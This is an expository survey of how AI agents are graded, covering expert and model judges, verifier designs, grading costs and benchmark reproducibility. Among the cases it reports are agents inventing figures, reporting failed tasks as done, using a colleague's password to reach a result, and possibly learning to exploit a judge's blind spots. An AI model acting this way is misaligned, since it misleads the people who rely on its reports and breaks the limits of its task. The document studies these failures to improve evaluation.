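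Experts can find some faults only by opening the right file. In one architecture project, the agent had to supply a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety points out that catching the fake requires opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Similarly, a typed-in number in a spreadsheet looks the same as one that a formula calculates. Dücker and colleagues found that six of their nine kinds of check depend on details that disappear when software converts a file to plain text or an image, so their bankers worked with the original files. It is unknown how often experts overlook such faults.

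### Is expert judgement a gold standard?

The Center for AI Safety calls its human verdicts "ground truth". The figures support that label much better for some kinds of verdict than for others.

The bankers' final labels are fairly reliable, and much of that reliability comes from the labelling procedure, not just the bankers' expertise. Two experts judged each criterion separately, then a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The reviewer also corrected verdicts where necessary, which helps because two experts can make the same mistake.

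A single expert's choice between two pieces of work is much weaker evidence. If every comparison in GDPval has one right answer, there are no ties and experts make mistakes independently, then agreement of 70.8% means that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote of three would still be wrong about 8% of the time.

Averaging over 1,980 comparisons makes the overall win rate precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from these errors. By the formula for pass rates given earlier, a model that deserved to win 30% of comparisons would appear to win about 37%. Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, making weak models look better and strong models look worse.

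This calculation treats disagreement as error, but two careful experts may want different things. One finance manager might prefer a clear report with a small mistake in an appendix, while another would reject any report with a wrong number. Either carelessness or different standards could explain why maintainers approved only 68% of the already merged human patches in METR's study, and why a second expert reversed 23% of GPT-5's losses. If experts disagree 29% of the time overall, and equally in both directions, about that rate of reversals would occur whatever the cause.

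Researchers could separate the two explanations by having experts grade the same work again some weeks later, without telling them it is a repeat. If experts often contradict their earlier grades, much of the disagreement is noise. If each expert is consistent but they still differ from one another, they have different standards. The agreement figures here all compare different graders, so they can't distinguish noise from different standards. The WebVoyager audit does show that some of the disagreement comes from standards, because two people who interpret "search for" differently would still disagree however carefully they worked.

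Using more evaluators and taking a majority vote reduces noise. But when evaluators disagree because their standards differ, the vote hides that disagreement, since a project that two of three evaluators accept gets the same pass as one that all three accept. A freelancer normally has one client per job, so if the evaluators are typical of clients, a project that only two of three accept has roughly a one-in-three chance of rejection. Publishing the individual votes would let readers see that risk.

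## Language models as judges, measured against experts

How well a model judge can stand in for experts depends on the underlying model, but also on what the judge can read.

### From a single prompt to an agent that opens files

Suppose the shop manager replaces the retail analyst with a model judge. The simplest judge receives a single prompt containing the request, a rubric and the text of the January report. It can detect advice that doesn't follow from the figures, but it can't check whether the figures match the shop's data. A judge that also reads the trajectory can check whether the agent ran the January report. An agentic judge can also open the agent's spreadsheet, recalculate the total and query the shop's database.

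In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as single-prompt judges. Each prompt contained one agent's work and one yes-or-no criterion, and people had labelled all 2,458 pairs. On research reports, the best judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the same final labels. On records of coding sessions, which were about seven times as long, the best judge (GPT-5.4) reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The criteria were fairly clear because Peng and colleagues had removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

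The judges' two main kinds of mistake were accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed its hidden instructions while refusing. The judge passed the assistant because the refusal was correct, even though the criterion was about the hidden instructions.

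Three of the strongest judges mostly misjudged different criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, so most errors came from individual models' tendencies rather than from criteria that were hard for all three. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, grades agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It makes about 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots, in these steps:

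1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
2. A model scores the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant few for each.
4. A model scores the rubric again with evidence from those screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A difference between the two scorings can expose an invented claim. One agent reported a 6.2% improvement when the page it had read gave 2.8%.
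5. A model looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. For example, an agent that had to compare shipping options for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart.
6. A separate call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier then lists the agent's errors and where they occurred. It reports two grades, a process score and an outcome. The process score is

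process score = points earned on applicable criteria / maximum points on applicable criteria.

The word "applicable" covers conditional requests. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only the criterion that fits the shop's stock counts. The outcome grade is yes or no. It differs most clearly from the process grade when a website blocks the agent. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process, but it fails on outcome because the user doesn't have the product.

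### Phantom criteria and cascading errors

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. One fault they fixed was phantom criteria, requirements that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed, but without these three phantom criteria it earned 5 of 6, enough to pass.

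Cascading errors occur when an agent loses points repeatedly for a single mistake. One task was to find the net worth of the NSYNC or Backstreet Boys member with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer. A rubric with linked criteria would penalise it for both the name and the net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points only for the name, then checks whether the agent properly looked up the net worth of the person it chose. The process score therefore shows that the agent can look up a fact but miscounted letters. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

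### Agreement with human labels

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. They compared the verifier with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer in one prompt. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions. It leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

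In each cell, the first figure is for the in-house labels and the second for the Browserbase labels.

| Judge | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier's kappa on the in-house runs was about 0.7 with most of the newer models that Rosset and colleagues tried. A better model explains only part of its lead over the older judges. When those judges also ran on GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge reached kappas of 0.43 and 0.36, and WebJudge reached 0.33 and 0.31.

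The Universal Verifier rarely passes a bad run but fails almost a third of the good ones, so it is better suited to choosing training examples than to estimating a success rate. The error rates in the table imply that about 58% of the in-house runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier would give a success rate of about 40% and WebVoyager's judge about 63%, so WebVoyager's judge would, by luck, come closer to the true rate despite having the worst individual verdicts. Only about 17% of the Browserbase runs succeeded. For those runs, the Universal Verifier would give a success rate of about 18% and WebVoyager's judge about 65%.

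Both sets of labels probably make the Universal Verifier look more accurate than it is. Its developers used the in-house runs to improve it, so those runs were not an independent test. The Browserbase annotators saw its verdict and reasoning before they gave their final labels. When they judged without seeing its verdict, its kappa with them was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. On outcomes, the claim by Rosset and colleagues that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other holds only for the labels people gave after reading its reasoning.

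After reading the verifier's output, annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. Some of these changes corrected clear mistakes. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but its search results showed a cheaper one than it chose. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate deference from correction. Showing other annotators equally confident arguments for wrong verdicts would help measure how often people defer.

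A judge's agreement on one set of runs may also be a poor predictor of its agreement on another. WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.70 in its original study, when it ran on an older model, but only 0.31 and 0.13 here.

Rosset and colleagues also tried to automate the design of the verifier, which had taken a human expert 32 experiments over three weeks. An AI agent that started with blank prompts and the same design principles took about a day and reached a kappa of about 0.55. It mostly made small corrections, whereas the expert found general rules, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's best version instead, it improved that version.

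### Gandalf and the bankers

Screenshots show much of what matters on a website but not the formulas in a spreadsheet. In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues released Gandalf, an agentic judge for work of this kind. They tested it on BankerVerifierBench, the set of 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks that the two bankers had labelled. Gandalf follows three design principles:

- Reactive verification means that the judge decides which files to open and which checks to run for each criterion, instead of following fixed steps.
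- Environment alignment means that it works with the same files, software and tools as the agent. It uses a copy, so it can't alter the work it is grading.
- Domain guidance means that it receives written conventions that the criteria leave out, such as accounting rules.

Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three other verifiers. AutoRubric reads the trajectory but not the finished files. Archipelago converts the changed files to text and grades from the text. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files but follows a planned workflow.

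A judge that passed every criterion would be 66% accurate, so the main measure was F1 on unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here precision is the share of criteria marked unmet that really were unmet, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that the judge found, so a judge that passed everything would score zero. Gandalf found 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly marked 111 others as unmet, so its precision and recall were both about 0.86.

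The table gives results with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. The second set of tasks, OpenClaw, involves personal errands such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

| Verifier | F1, banking | Cost of grading all 24 banking tasks | F1, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.864 | $9.81 | 0.955 |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | $46.73 | 0.842 |
| AutoRubric | 0.80–0.86* | $80.92 | 0.934 |
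| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | $53.25 | 0.827 |

*Range implied by its overall error rate of 11.1%.

Archipelago's small deficit on banking could be due to chance. Its deficit was much larger on OpenClaw, where the evidence is often a change in an application, such as a sent message. A text copy of the files may not capture such changes well. Scores on OpenClaw are higher partly because more of its criteria were unmet. A judge that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.747 on OpenClaw and 0.504 on banking.

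Gandalf's error rates were highest on criteria about visual style (16.1%), tracing a value from one file or sheet to another (15.4%) and accounting conventions (10.9%). It was wrong on fewer than 5% of criteria about whether a stated number or required section was present. AutoRubric's error rates were highest on visual style (17.0%) and accounting conventions (16.2%). Judging either requires inspecting the finished file, which AutoRubric cannot do.

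The choice of model affected which kind of error Gandalf made more than it affected F1. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf wrongly passed about 14% of the unmet criteria and wrongly failed 7% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the figures were about 3% and 16%, and F1 was slightly lower, at 0.849. A developer worried about rewarding bad work would probably prefer GPT-6.1-Sol despite its lower F1.

Gandalf disagreed with the final labels on 9.2% of criteria, and the two bankers had disagreed with each other on 7.9%. The 7.9% includes both bankers' mistakes, so comparing the two rates makes Gandalf look closer to a banker's reliability than it was. If the bankers erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 4% of the time, less than half Gandalf's rate. Even with GPT-5.4, the most accurate of its thoroughly tested models, Gandalf was wrong on about 8%. The same objection applies to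 *ClawTrack* (2026), which compares a judge's agreement with averaged expert scores (kappa 0.851) to the experts' agreement with each other (kappa 0.874). Averaging removes some of the experts' errors, so the judge was measured against a more accurate standard than the experts were.

It is also unclear how much each design principle contributes. Switching off the domain guidance, the special data tools or both had no measurable effect, with F1 staying between 0.873 and 0.881. Dücker and colleagues suggest this is because many criteria already stated the expected value and the agent being graded had often saved the source data in its files. RewardKit, a separate verifier that also lets an agent inspect the original files, was about as accurate as Gandalf and cost 24–44% less with the same models. The advantage therefore most plausibly comes from letting the judge open and examine the work.

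### Why a simple rubric won in RAND's study

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, appears to point the other way. It compared a single prompt containing an expert rubric with four more elaborate methods. Two of these split the grading into separate items or weighted subcriteria. The other two had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail or a program tune the prompt on artificial examples.

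The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. Only the DNA-ordering task involved agents.

| Task | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
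| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |

The single rubric was clearly best on two tasks and about level with the closest competing methods on the other two. RAND's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to baseline graders that also used a single rubric but ran on weaker models. It therefore mainly measures the benefit of a better model, not the gain over the elaborate methods.

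Some of the elaborate methods seem to have malfunctioned. On DNA ordering, four models had exactly the same 18.8% error with their tuned prompts, perhaps because the prompts led them to give every attempt the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect the tuning fitted the artificial examples too closely.

These results are compatible with those for Gandalf and the Universal Verifier, because RAND's methods changed the grader's instructions but gave it no new evidence. The prompt already contains the whole school essay, so splitting the rubric into twenty parts gives the grader no more information about it. But a text copy of a bank's spreadsheet may lose its formulas, and a judge may overlook screenshots from a long web run. The complexity of Gandalf and the Universal Verifier is mainly in how they find such evidence.

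*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also supports giving a judge more evidence. Its judge can inspect the screen, files and databases after an attempt. It wrongly passed 7.7% of failed phone tasks and 13.9% of failed desktop tasks, about half the rates of a judge that read the supplied record once. The benchmarks' own programs, not experts, provided the correct verdicts. VeriCUA's judge could also abstain, which counted as a rejection and probably accounts for some of the improvement.

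The source of the rubric also matters. RAND started with rubrics from experts or the original benchmark, so having a model rewrite them could easily add phantom criteria. Most web tasks have no rubric, so the Universal Verifier has to write one, and part of its improvement came from removing unnecessary criteria. Gandalf uses the experts' criteria unchanged, and extra guidance did not measurably help it.

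Splitting a rubric can still help a weak model. On the biology questions, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Peng and colleagues found that single-prompt judges became less accurate on coding sessions when they had to check four or five criteria at once. Gandalf did best with 16 criteria per session, and smaller groups didn't help, possibly because it can return to the files for each criterion. RAND tested only older models without extended reasoning, so its ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

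When the work fits in a prompt, a single model call with an expert's rubric is a sensible starting point. A more complex judge is worth trying when the evidence that decides the grade is outside the prompt.

### What agreement with experts cannot show

If the experts and the judge both overlook a fault, the comparison counts it as agreement. The Browserbase annotators passed some runs that they later decided had failed. Until they changed their minds, a judge that made the same mistakes would have scored better than one that caught them. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS pick-up points because the services sounded normal for UPS, although no screenshot showed them. A language model could easily make the same assumption, since it has also learned what such places usually offer.

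Adjusting a judge to match experts improves it where the experts are right, but can also build in their mistakes. *Trace2Eval* (2026) refined a judge's instructions using the judge's disagreements with human graders until it reached human-level agreement on several aspects of code quality.

A judge can also make mistakes that an expert would not. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that graded a financial memo from extracted text and tables, without the memo's charts. The judge marked the chart criteria as correct anyway, while noting that it could not verify the data. It gave a memo known to be perfect a score of 0.5, which rose to 0.98 once the judge was given the images. It then caught a chart in another memo that showed a loss as a gain. Anyone who opened the memo would have noticed the charts, but in a test set with few charts, this fault would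 barely affect the agreement rate.

The choice of test runs also limits the results. All 246 runs in CUAVerifierBench come from one small agent, Fara-7B, and BankerVerifierBench has one attempt per task, by either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5. Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes. A judge can also favour some agents over others, as the GPT-4o judge did when it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts' verdicts. An agent trained to score well with a judge may learn to make the mistakes that the judge misses. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate verifier leads to better-trained agents.

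Planting known errors in correct work is a way to test a grader without an expert's verdict. Shi and colleagues did this with grading programs that AI models had written. They changed the most important number in each of 38 documents. None of the programs failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The same test would work on model judges and on experts, and it could reveal errors that both miss.

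## Cost and reproducibility of the three kinds of grader

A judge that agrees well with experts may still cost too much to run on every attempt, or give a different score when someone repeats the test. These limits often determine which kind of grader a benchmark uses.

### Fixed cost and unit cost

People often call automatic graders scalable, but grading has two costs, and a grader can be cheap on one and expensive on the other. The fixed cost covers preparing a task, which includes writing and testing its rule or rubric. The unit cost is the cost of grading one more attempt. For *n* attempts at a task,

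total cost = fixed cost + *n* × unit cost.

*EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build evaluations, records the cost of developing an evaluation separately from the cost of running it.

Suppose the shop manager's task needs a grader, and programmers and retail experts each cost $80 an hour. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| Grader | Fixed cost | Unit cost | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
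|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | $800 (10 hours) | $0.10 | $801 | $810 | $1,300 |
| Expert | $80 (1 hour) | $40 (30 minutes) | $480 | $4,080 | $200,080 |
| Model judge | $320 (4 hours) | $0.50 | $325 | $370 | $2,820 |

The rule is cheaper than the expert when 800 + 0.10*n* < 80 + 40*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts graded. This gives *n* > 720 / 39.90 ≈ 18.05, so the rule is cheaper for 19 or more attempts. A benchmark that ran 16 models once each would fall just short of that number, while a developer who trains a model with the grader would reach it almost immediately.

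The break-even point depends heavily on how long the expert takes. It falls to 5 attempts if a review takes two hours and rises to 55 if it takes ten minutes. Against the model judge, the rule becomes cheaper only after 1,200 attempts. On these figures, cost is a good reason to replace an expert but seldom a reason to prefer a rule to a model judge. (The comparison assumes that someone can write a rule for the task at all, and that the three graders are equally accurate.)

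### Published costs

Rule-based graders and model judges can both take a lot of work to set up. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks on computers, phones and websites, and programs check the final state of each. The tasks took about 2,400 hours to write and another 400 to double-check, or roughly nine hours each. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 web-search tasks, each with its own script for a model judge, and took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight per task. Both totals include writing the tasks as well as their graders.

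Rubrics for complex work take even longer to write. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Each of the 20 rubrics covers one paper and took several weeks to develop with one of that paper's authors. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria.

AI models can now do much of this preparation. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports that a task costs $35–40 and takes one to two hours when an AI agent writes both the task and its checks on the final state. People still audit each task, and the reported cost appears to exclude their time. *EnactToM* (2026) reports a cost of $1–10 for a generated task with formal checks. Generating one candidate costs $0.74, but most candidates fail the checks, so each accepted task costs $9.70.

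Published unit costs vary even more. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to grade office tasks such as assembling a contract bid. The table compares its costs with those from PaperBench and three studies discussed earlier.

| Grader | Work graded | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (Starace and colleagues) | Replication of a paper | Tens of hours |
| Expert (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Professional task | Over an hour per comparison |
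| Three evaluators (Mazeika and colleagues) | Freelance project | About 11 minutes each |
| o1 (Starace and colleagues) | Replication of a paper | $830 |
| o3-mini (Starace and colleagues) | Replication of a paper | $66 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Starace and colleagues) | Replication of a paper | $8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Li and colleagues) | Office task | About $0.58–0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Li and colleagues) | Office task | About $0.02–0.03 |
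| Gandalf (Dücker and colleagues) | Banking task | About $0.41 |

A rule's unit cost is usually just a little computing time.

PaperBench's judge is expensive because it grades every criterion in a separate call, and each call includes the paper, the whole rubric and up to ten of the agent's files. Grading one submission uses about 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and costs $66. That is still far less than the $1,600 an expert would cost for 20 hours at $80 an hour.

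A more expensive judge can be only slightly better. Against human labels, o1 had an F1 of 0.84, and o3-mini had 0.83 at about a twelfth of the cost. The cheapest judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Li and colleagues chose Grok after finding that its scores were within 0.7 points of those from Opus 4.5. That supports using Grok as a cheaper substitute for Opus 4.5, but doesn't show that either agrees with experts.

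Running the agent often costs more than grading it. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by an agent running on o1 costs $400, so replacing the $66 judge with a free rule would save only 14% of the total. Task length also affects cost. *EvalResearchBench* compared two AI-built test sets on which the agents completed similar numbers of items, and one cost 7 to 17 times as much to run as the other.

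Some of the fixed cost also recurs, because tasks need repairs after release. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its makers had people and AI models review the tasks, and they tested the tasks for exploits. Within months, the benchmark had more than 50 open defect reports from users. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks that produced version 2.1.

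### Four senses of "reproducible"

A benchmark result can be reproducible in four senses:

- the grader gives the same verdict on the same output
- the score stays stable when the agent runs again
- another team gets the same score with its own set-up
- the score means the same thing a year later

A deterministic grader guarantees only that the same output gets the same verdict. Reproducing a benchmark result also depends on the agent, the other test settings, and how well the benchmark is maintained.

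### The same output, graded again

*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model judges vary. Its 100 data-engineering tasks are based on real company code, and experts wrote a separate grading script for each. Two model judges, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the same outputs by Claude Opus 4.8 three times, using prompts that followed the scripts' criteria.

The three scores for a task had an average standard deviation of 6.35 points out of 100 with GLM and 1.99 with DeepSeek. GLM's largest standard deviation on a task was above 55 points, about what scores of 0, 0 and 96 would give. The scripts gave identical scores every time.

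Much of this noise cancels out in a benchmark's overall score. If every task had a standard deviation of 6.35 and the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average over 100 tasks would be about 0.6 points, or somewhat more if a few tasks varied as much as GLM's worst case. That could still change the order of the top three models, which scored 74.9, 74.3 and 73.8 under the scripts. Averages were similarly stable in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. Its judges' mean F1 score differed by at most 0.6% over three runs, so it ran each judge only once.

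The judges in DataClawEval were also more generous than the scripts, giving average scores of 82.1 and 84.4, compared with 74.3. Meng and colleagues treat the scripts' scores as the truth and conclude that rule-based grading is irreplaceable, but disagreement alone doesn't prove the judges wrong. Experts had checked that each script gave full marks to the reference solution and took marks off a deliberately altered one, but this check could miss a script that rejects a correct solution nobody foresaw. Most tasks also give 30% of the marks for how the agent worked, such as whether it explored the data sufficiently, and two careful experts could easily disagree about that.

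The judges awarded more than 13 points on a criterion worth at most 5, an error that a simple program could catch without a reference score. They couldn't run the agent's code, so the study shows the weakness of judges that only read text. An agentic judge with access to the database might do much better.

### The same agent, run again

Meng and colleagues also had four agents attempt each task three times and graded each attempt with the scripts. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores on a task averaged 12.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest agent, and 26.8 for Hy3, the least steady. Hy3 solved 75.5% of the tasks at least once but only 49.0% all three times.

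These gaps correspond to a standard deviation of very roughly 7 to 16 points per task, more than either judge's average. The judges graded a different agent, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that replacing a model judge with a rule would not reduce the larger source of variation. Rerunning the agent does reduce it, but one run of a benchmark like *OSWorld-Pro* can cost thousands of dollars per model, which is partly why its makers ran each model once.

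Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, studied both kinds of repetition at Meta. Their AI agent builds coding benchmarks from a company's past code changes. If a change has no suitable tests, a model judge compares the tested agent's patch with the one the company adopted and scores it from 0 to 100. A patch passes if it reaches a set threshold.

To check stability, they used two more benchmarks built by the same system, with 105 and 150 tasks. They ran each agent setting three times, then graded the results twice with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Opus 4.8. Up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. GPT-5.5's two gradings agreed at 0.81 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Even so, repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores, while differences between tasks explained 65–73% and differences between graders 11–24%.

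The two judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. This difference matters little for a ranking if it applies equally to every agent, but it can greatly change a pass rate, because a patch that scores 70 with one judge may score above 80 with the other and pass a threshold of 75. Shahidi and colleagues therefore keep the judge fixed along with the benchmark and advise recalibrating the threshold if the judge changes.

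A stable ranking of models is also weak evidence that a judge works. Another test used a deliberately broken judge that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. It still put all five pairs of models in the expected order, while passing at least 90% of each model's patches. Stronger models may write better accounts. The ranking can also change with the grader, as it did when the GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen above GPT-4o.

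### The same test, run by another team

Another team may use different settings for the steps between the question and the score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They found 15 recurring kinds of fault, in areas ranging from the prompt to the way a benchmark averages its results. Single choices moved some scores by more than 80 points:

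| Choice | Model and benchmark | One setting | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit of 5 or 16 tokens | GPT-5.4 on SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Whole answer must match, or only its beginning | Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Drop unreadable answers, or count them as wrong | Gemma-4 on part of CTI-Bench | 100% | 0.2% |

On SecEval, every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the service running it required a limit of at least 16 tokens. The 0.3% score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. On CTI-Bench, the grader could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct.

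The audit applied the two deterministic matching rules for RedSage-Bench to the same stored answers. Each rule would give the same score on every run, but the scores of two teams that chose different rules would differ by almost 80 points.

These are the extreme cases, and the median difference among the eight models affected by the choice of matching or extraction rule was only 1.3 points. Rankings were less robust, with nine of the ten models moving at least three places on at least one benchmark when Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings. Their standard settings include a model judge and are one of several reasonable choices, so the new rankings aren't necessarily the right ones. But other teams would struggle to recreate the old rankings, because 44 of the 72 settings examined were not documented well enough to reproduce.

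Agent benchmarks have even more settings, such as the time limit, than the question-answering benchmarks the audit covered. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, but Buchanan and colleagues found that the gap closed when they allowed more time. More time also shrank a 30-point gap to 5 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so the original gaps mostly reflected differences in the scaffolds' speed.

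Time limits also affected DataClawEval's ranking. GLM 5.2 ran out of time on 22 of its 100 tasks and scored zero on them, which put it eleventh of 16 models with 68.8 points. Its average on the tasks it finished was 82.1, higher than any other model's. That average probably overstates its ability, since the unfinished tasks may have been harder. Still, a team with a faster connection to the model could get a noticeably better score from the same grader.

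### The same score, a year later

A benchmark that relies on a model judge needs that judge to remain available. Starace and colleagues name a dated version of o3-mini, which fixes the grading model, though its verdicts can still vary. Some older benchmarks have kept their judges for years. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the official versions of the chatbot benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto still used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in January 2026.

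Freezing a judge keeps scores comparable but also preserves its mistakes. If the company that runs the judge retires it, nobody can grade a new agent in the same way. A judge with openly published weights avoids this, because anyone can keep a copy. If the weights aren't public, the benchmark's maintainers can have the old and new judges grade the same stored outputs before the old one is retired, which would reveal a shift in scores like the 11.5-point one above. Starace and colleagues expect better judges to make PaperBench's scores more reliable over time, but a better judge's scores won't be directly comparable with the old scores.

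Changes to websites and software can break a task even if its grader stays the same. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench, 12 had problems caused by changes in software packages, online services or web pages. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk in OS-Omni by building 18 applications, including a shop, a bank and a travel-booking site. The 180 tasks that use these applications, out of 300, should last longer as a result, although an agent that can use the imitation bank may still have trouble with a real one. Shen and colleagues also plan to release harder tasks in numbered versions, so a score will be hard to interpret without its version number.

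Correcting an answer key makes a benchmark more accurate but changes what its scores mean. In cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues used an automated search to check 998 answers in the key that differed from most models' answers, and confirmed that 238 were wrong. Fixing them would raise the scores of models that had answered those questions correctly, much as regrading raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench.

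Buchanan and colleagues measured the effect of such repairs by running 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Their fitted line is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

so an agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would typically score about 54% on version 2.1. The largest gains were over 10 points, while the two weakest agents lost ground. The order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), but some agents moved by up to three places. Anyone who compared a new agent's score on version 2.1 with an old agent's on version 2.0 could mistake the repairs for progress.

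Regrading stored outputs keeps old and new scores comparable only if the task hasn't changed. If it has, someone has to run the agents again. Rerunning an o1 agent on all 20 PaperBench papers would cost about $8,000, not including grading.

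## Whether a correct result without evidence should count

The counts in earlier sections include lucky guesses as correct attempts because their results were right. Whether a benchmark should credit them is a separate question, and the answer can affect a large share of the recorded successes.

### What a matching answer can hide

Suppose the agent in the best-seller task reports the three right names. It could have reached them in any of these ways:

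- It guessed, as in the earlier example.
- It recalled the names from its training data without opening the shop's records.
- It drew a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. It might have read the report for the whole year and assumed that January was the same.
- It broke a rule, for example by using a colleague's password to open the report.

An agent that guesses, recalls or jumps to a conclusion lacks evidence grounding. An agent that breaks a rule may have excellent evidence, but it did something the task forbids. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a "corrupt success", meaning a right end state reached through procedural violations. (Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the similar term "false success" for a different problem, a failed task that the agent reports as done.)

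### Right answers without support

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records. The agent has to find the right volume in a cloud drive, read the page and reply with one number, which a program compares with an accepted range. Grok 4.7 passed 38 of its 210 attempts. The program checks only the number, so four of these attempts passed even though their figures appeared in no tool output.

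Those four answers may have come from memory rather than guesswork. A blind guess at a dollar amount would almost never pass, because it must usually fall within about a dollar of the answer key. Models have memorised many historical financial statistics, and Tambi and colleagues could not rule out recall.

In another 13 passing attempts, agents took their figures from outside the archive, for instance from another copy of a volume. Tambi and colleagues counted these as failures. The benchmark therefore rejected some answers that had a real source and accepted four with no visible source, although the instructions required agents to ground every figure in the documents.

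In a clearer case of recall from *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, an agent recommended a Google data analytics course as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. The strongest agent in the study, Gemini CUA, succeeded on 83.2% of tasks, but only 48.6% of tasks ended in a success supported by evidence the agent had observed.

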